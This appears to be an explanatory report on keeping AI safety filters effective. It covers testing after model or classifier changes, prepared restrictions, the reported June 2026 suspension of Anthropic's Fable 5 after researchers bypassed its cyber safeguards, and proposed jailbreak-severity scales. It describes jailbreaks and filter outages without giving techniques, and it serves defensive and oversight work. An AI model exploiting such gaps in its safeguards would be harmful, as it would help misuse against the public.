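While the filter is down, the model helps with nearly every harmful attempt. Marlow's filter normally misses 1.2% of these attempts, so one day without it produces about as many harmful answers as 83 ordinary days.

A model that refuses most harmful requests limits this damage, but it can also hide the outage. If the test request is plainly harmful, the model refuses it even with the filter down, and software that checks only whether the request was refused will report no problem. The test should check for the filter's own status code instead.

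### A new model behind an old filter

Replacing the model changes the whole system, even if the filter stays the same. An output classifier trained on the old model's answers may miss dangerous answers that the new model words differently. A probe trained on the old model's activations may give meaningless scores on the new one. The new model may also refuse less often, as *BioTIER* found when it retested two services under unchanged product names. Even if the miss rate stays the same, each miss may do more harm because the new model gives better help.

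Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how much a change of model can matter. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests new releases and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A business that switched from Astra to Neon would start with a rate about four times as high. Its own filter might make up the difference, but the business would have to test the filter with Neon to find out.

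A change to the fallback model is easier to overlook. When Fable 5 returned in July, its new cyber classifier sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. By August, the biology classifier was sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as capable but below Fable 5's level in biology. A more capable fallback model is better for people with harmless questions, but it may also give more help to people with harmful ones.

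Marlow can decide in advance which tests each change requires:

| Change | What to test before customers use it |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The full comparison with the filter off and on |
| Retrained classifier or new policy | Both error rates for every topic, and every jailbreak found so far |
| New threshold | Both error rates, recalculated from stored scores if nothing else has changed |
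| New fallback model | Harmful requests that the filter flags, sent to the new model |
| New route, tool or file type | The marker text, then harmful and harmless requests of the new kind |
| Update to the surrounding software | The marker text, and a trial with the classifier stopped |

Old jailbreaks belong in the test set because retraining a classifier can undo an earlier fix. Marlow can also run a new classifier alongside the old one for a few days, recording the new one's decisions without acting on them, and then read the cases where the two disagree.

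### A prepared way to restrict the service

Some restrictions depend on the same classifier that may have failed, so Marlow needs at least one that doesn't:

| Restriction | Does it work with the classifier down? | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | No | More people with harmless requests |
| Send one subject to a weaker model | No, because the classifier has to recognise the subject | Everyone who asks about that subject |
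| Replace the model on one route | Yes, if the replacement is safe without a filter | Everyone on that route |
| Admit only verified customers | Yes, though a verified customer can still misuse the model | Everyone else |
| Suspend the model | Yes | Everyone |

An engineer on duty should be able to apply any of these at any hour, without writing new software or waiting for a manager. Marlow should also practise applying them. A reseller may run its own copy of the service, which a switch at Marlow's office won't stop.

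Anthropic had to use the last option, a complete shutdown, in June because it couldn't identify the foreign nationals whom the government's order covered. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls could prevent another complete shutdown, but the company would have to collect more personal data from all its users.

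Business customers also need a plan. The error message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8. A company that had already tested its product with that model could have switched the same evening.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. During the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. Amazon researchers still found a way past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

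At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national-security authorities but didn't explain the specific concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Willison lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, according to his log.

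Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but its users were known and approved. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about "significant progress" in the negotiations.

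Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't claim that.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost 19 days offline. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

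### The dispute over the order

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the same exploit demonstration when Anthropic tested weaker models. In its first statement, Anthropic also complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

The comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but not of what a more skilled attacker could have obtained with the same method, because the model behind Fable 5's filter is much better at hacking than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. To check this, an outsider would need to see the technique's results on harder tasks.

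Anthropic's own rules also make the case less clear-cut. Anthropic describes the behaviour that the technique unlocked as routine defensive work inside the filter's safety margin. But its list of blocked uses, published after the return, puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a category outside that margin. The single demonstration seems to have been exploit development. It may have been too simple to matter, but the filter let through a kind of help it was supposed to stop.

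The government hasn't published its reasoning. It may have worried less about the particular vulnerabilities than about how an exceptionally capable model's safeguards had shown a weakness within days of release. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* mentions a report that Mythos had helped the National Security Agency break into classified systems within hours. If officials believed that, they could reasonably have wanted even a small weakness fixed before they knew its extent.

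Outside commentators were mostly sceptical. Techzine called the bypass minor at most and the response outsized, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and, according to Steptoe, couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. He had some reason to wonder, because in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. DeepLearning.AI's article objects mainly to the lack of a predictable process. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

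The public record is clear on the sequence of events and on the fact that the bypass was real, since Anthropic acknowledged it against its own interest. We can't tell from the record whether the order was proportionate, because the government's evidence remains private and the comparison with weaker models, the 99% figure and CAISI's verdict all come from Anthropic. CAISI's favourable view of the original safeguards doesn't prove that the order was wrong, since a strong filter can still have a serious gap.

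Later tests support Anthropic's claim that the repaired system was strong. In July, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest, one of which was Fable 5. The new classifier was already in use by then, so these tests don't show how well the filter worked on 12 June.

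### The price of the fix

Anthropic didn't say how many more false alarms its new classifier would raise in routine coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive at its first release. After it returned, some reported more restrictions on coding and blocks on basic biology questions. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, these users faced more restrictions for very little additional safety.

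After any urgent repair, an assessor should ask for both error rates: the share of harmful requests the filter misses and the share of harmless requests it blocks. A figure such as "99% of harmful requests blocked" doesn't measure the second rate, and a developer can reach it by making the filter block far too much.

Anthropic loosened the biology filter on 7 August. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Experts inside and outside the company advised on the new policy, and in Anthropic's tests the retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now get help with ordinary health questions, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

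The 85% figure is the drop in blocked requests, but Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate. Suppose a filter used to block 1,000 requests a day and now blocks 150, without blocking anything it used to allow. A reviewer could read 300 of the 850 newly allowed requests. If none of the 300 were harmful, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than about nine of the 850 (1%) were harmful. This check covers only ordinary traffic. Attackers may behave differently, so the developer also has to repeat the tests with known harmful requests and jailbreaks.

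Fable 5.1 brought another change in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new policy allows searches for software vulnerabilities. The figure doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. An assessor's more immediate problem is that June test results no longer described the cyber filter in July, the biology filter in August or the new model in September.

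### Scoring a jailbreak

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no common scale for deciding how serious the bypass was. Anthropic proposed one when it announced Fable 5's return, and soon afterwards published a fuller draft written with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale adds up scores for capability gain (how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth (how many kinds of attack it works on), ease of weaponization and discoverability.

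The sum determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

A jailbreak's score depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell when it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly. SecurityBrief UK explains that the same jailbreak would not count today, because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw.

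Under this rule, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would apparently rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That rating may be correct, but Anthropic drafted the scale while defending itself against the opposite conclusion, so someone outside the company should confirm how the baseline works before a regulator relies on it.

Later in the year, the Frontier Model Forum published a similar scale, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores nearly the same four factors from 0 to 3, then combines the first two into a severity score and the other two into a likelihood score. The capability gain also limits how high or low the final rating can go.

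In one invented failure at Marlow, a researcher with special access spends months on a universal jailbreak that works only with an expert's constant guidance, then reports it privately. In a second invented failure, a software update stops the filter at the reseller from Friday evening until Monday morning. The Forum's framework covers jailbreaks rather than outages, but its factors are useful for both.

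| Factor | Private universal jailbreak | Weekend outage at the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3: the model works as if it had no safeguards | 3: the same |
| Scope | 3: it works on unrelated kinds of attack | 3: the same |
| Ease of deployment | 0: an expert has to guide every step | 3: a beginner can ask plainly, if the model can carry out the attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0: it took months and special access | 3: there is no technique to find |
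| Total | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The outage gets the highest possible score because the model is permissive. A model that refused plain requests would still require a jailbreak, which would lower the scores for deployment and discovery.

But the total doesn't show how many people exploited the failure. The reseller has 3% of Marlow's traffic, and if it also has 3% of the nearly 14 harmful attempts a day, a 60-hour outage would expose the public to about one harmful attempt. If the researcher's technique leaked and criminals used it on the main API for six months, it could do far more harm despite its lower initial score. Marlow should treat the score as a measure of what could happen and estimate the actual exposure separately.

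Resilient Cyber makes a similar criticism, based on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores became the main basis for repair deadlines even though they don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal deadlines on them. Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. Its writer, a founding member of a rival project run by the software security organisation OWASP, would prefer an independent body to own the scale and suggests that project.

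Neither scale is an accepted standard yet. Anthropic has used its own to describe Fable 5.1. The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on its version until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that one came from the other. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are four of the Forum's six members, so the companies whose products the scale would rate still control it.

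### The first day after a failure

If Marlow's routine works, the reseller's outage won't last the weekend. The marker text gets an ordinary reply within five minutes of the update, and the engineer on duty repeats the test by hand. If the result is the same, the engineer moves the reseller's customers to a weaker model that is safe without a filter, or closes the route. The engineer can look for the cause once customers can no longer reach the permissive model.

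Marlow then has to find out what people asked while the filter was down. It can run the repaired classifier over the stored conversations and have staff read the ones it flags, including the model's answers. This depends on keeping records, and some customers don't want the developer to keep any. Anthropic is building a system that stores the data in a cloud the customer controls. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. If a filter failed on their traffic, Anthropic would have little to search afterwards.

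A jailbreak, by contrast, usually comes to light when someone outside the company finds it, so Marlow needs a public address for reports and staff who read them at night and at weekends. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying temporary protection as soon as it confirms their severity. Speed matters because Russian criminals have already used jailbreaks in cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

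Marlow may also have to tell others. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. The Frontier Model Forum has a system for its members to exchange information about threats. A smaller company outside the Forum should at least warn its reseller and the supplier of its classifier, since other customers may have the same weakness.

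Before reopening the route, Marlow repeats the filter-on test on it and stops the classifier to confirm that the service now blocks requests when the classifier is down. It also checks whether the same update has reached the website or the API.
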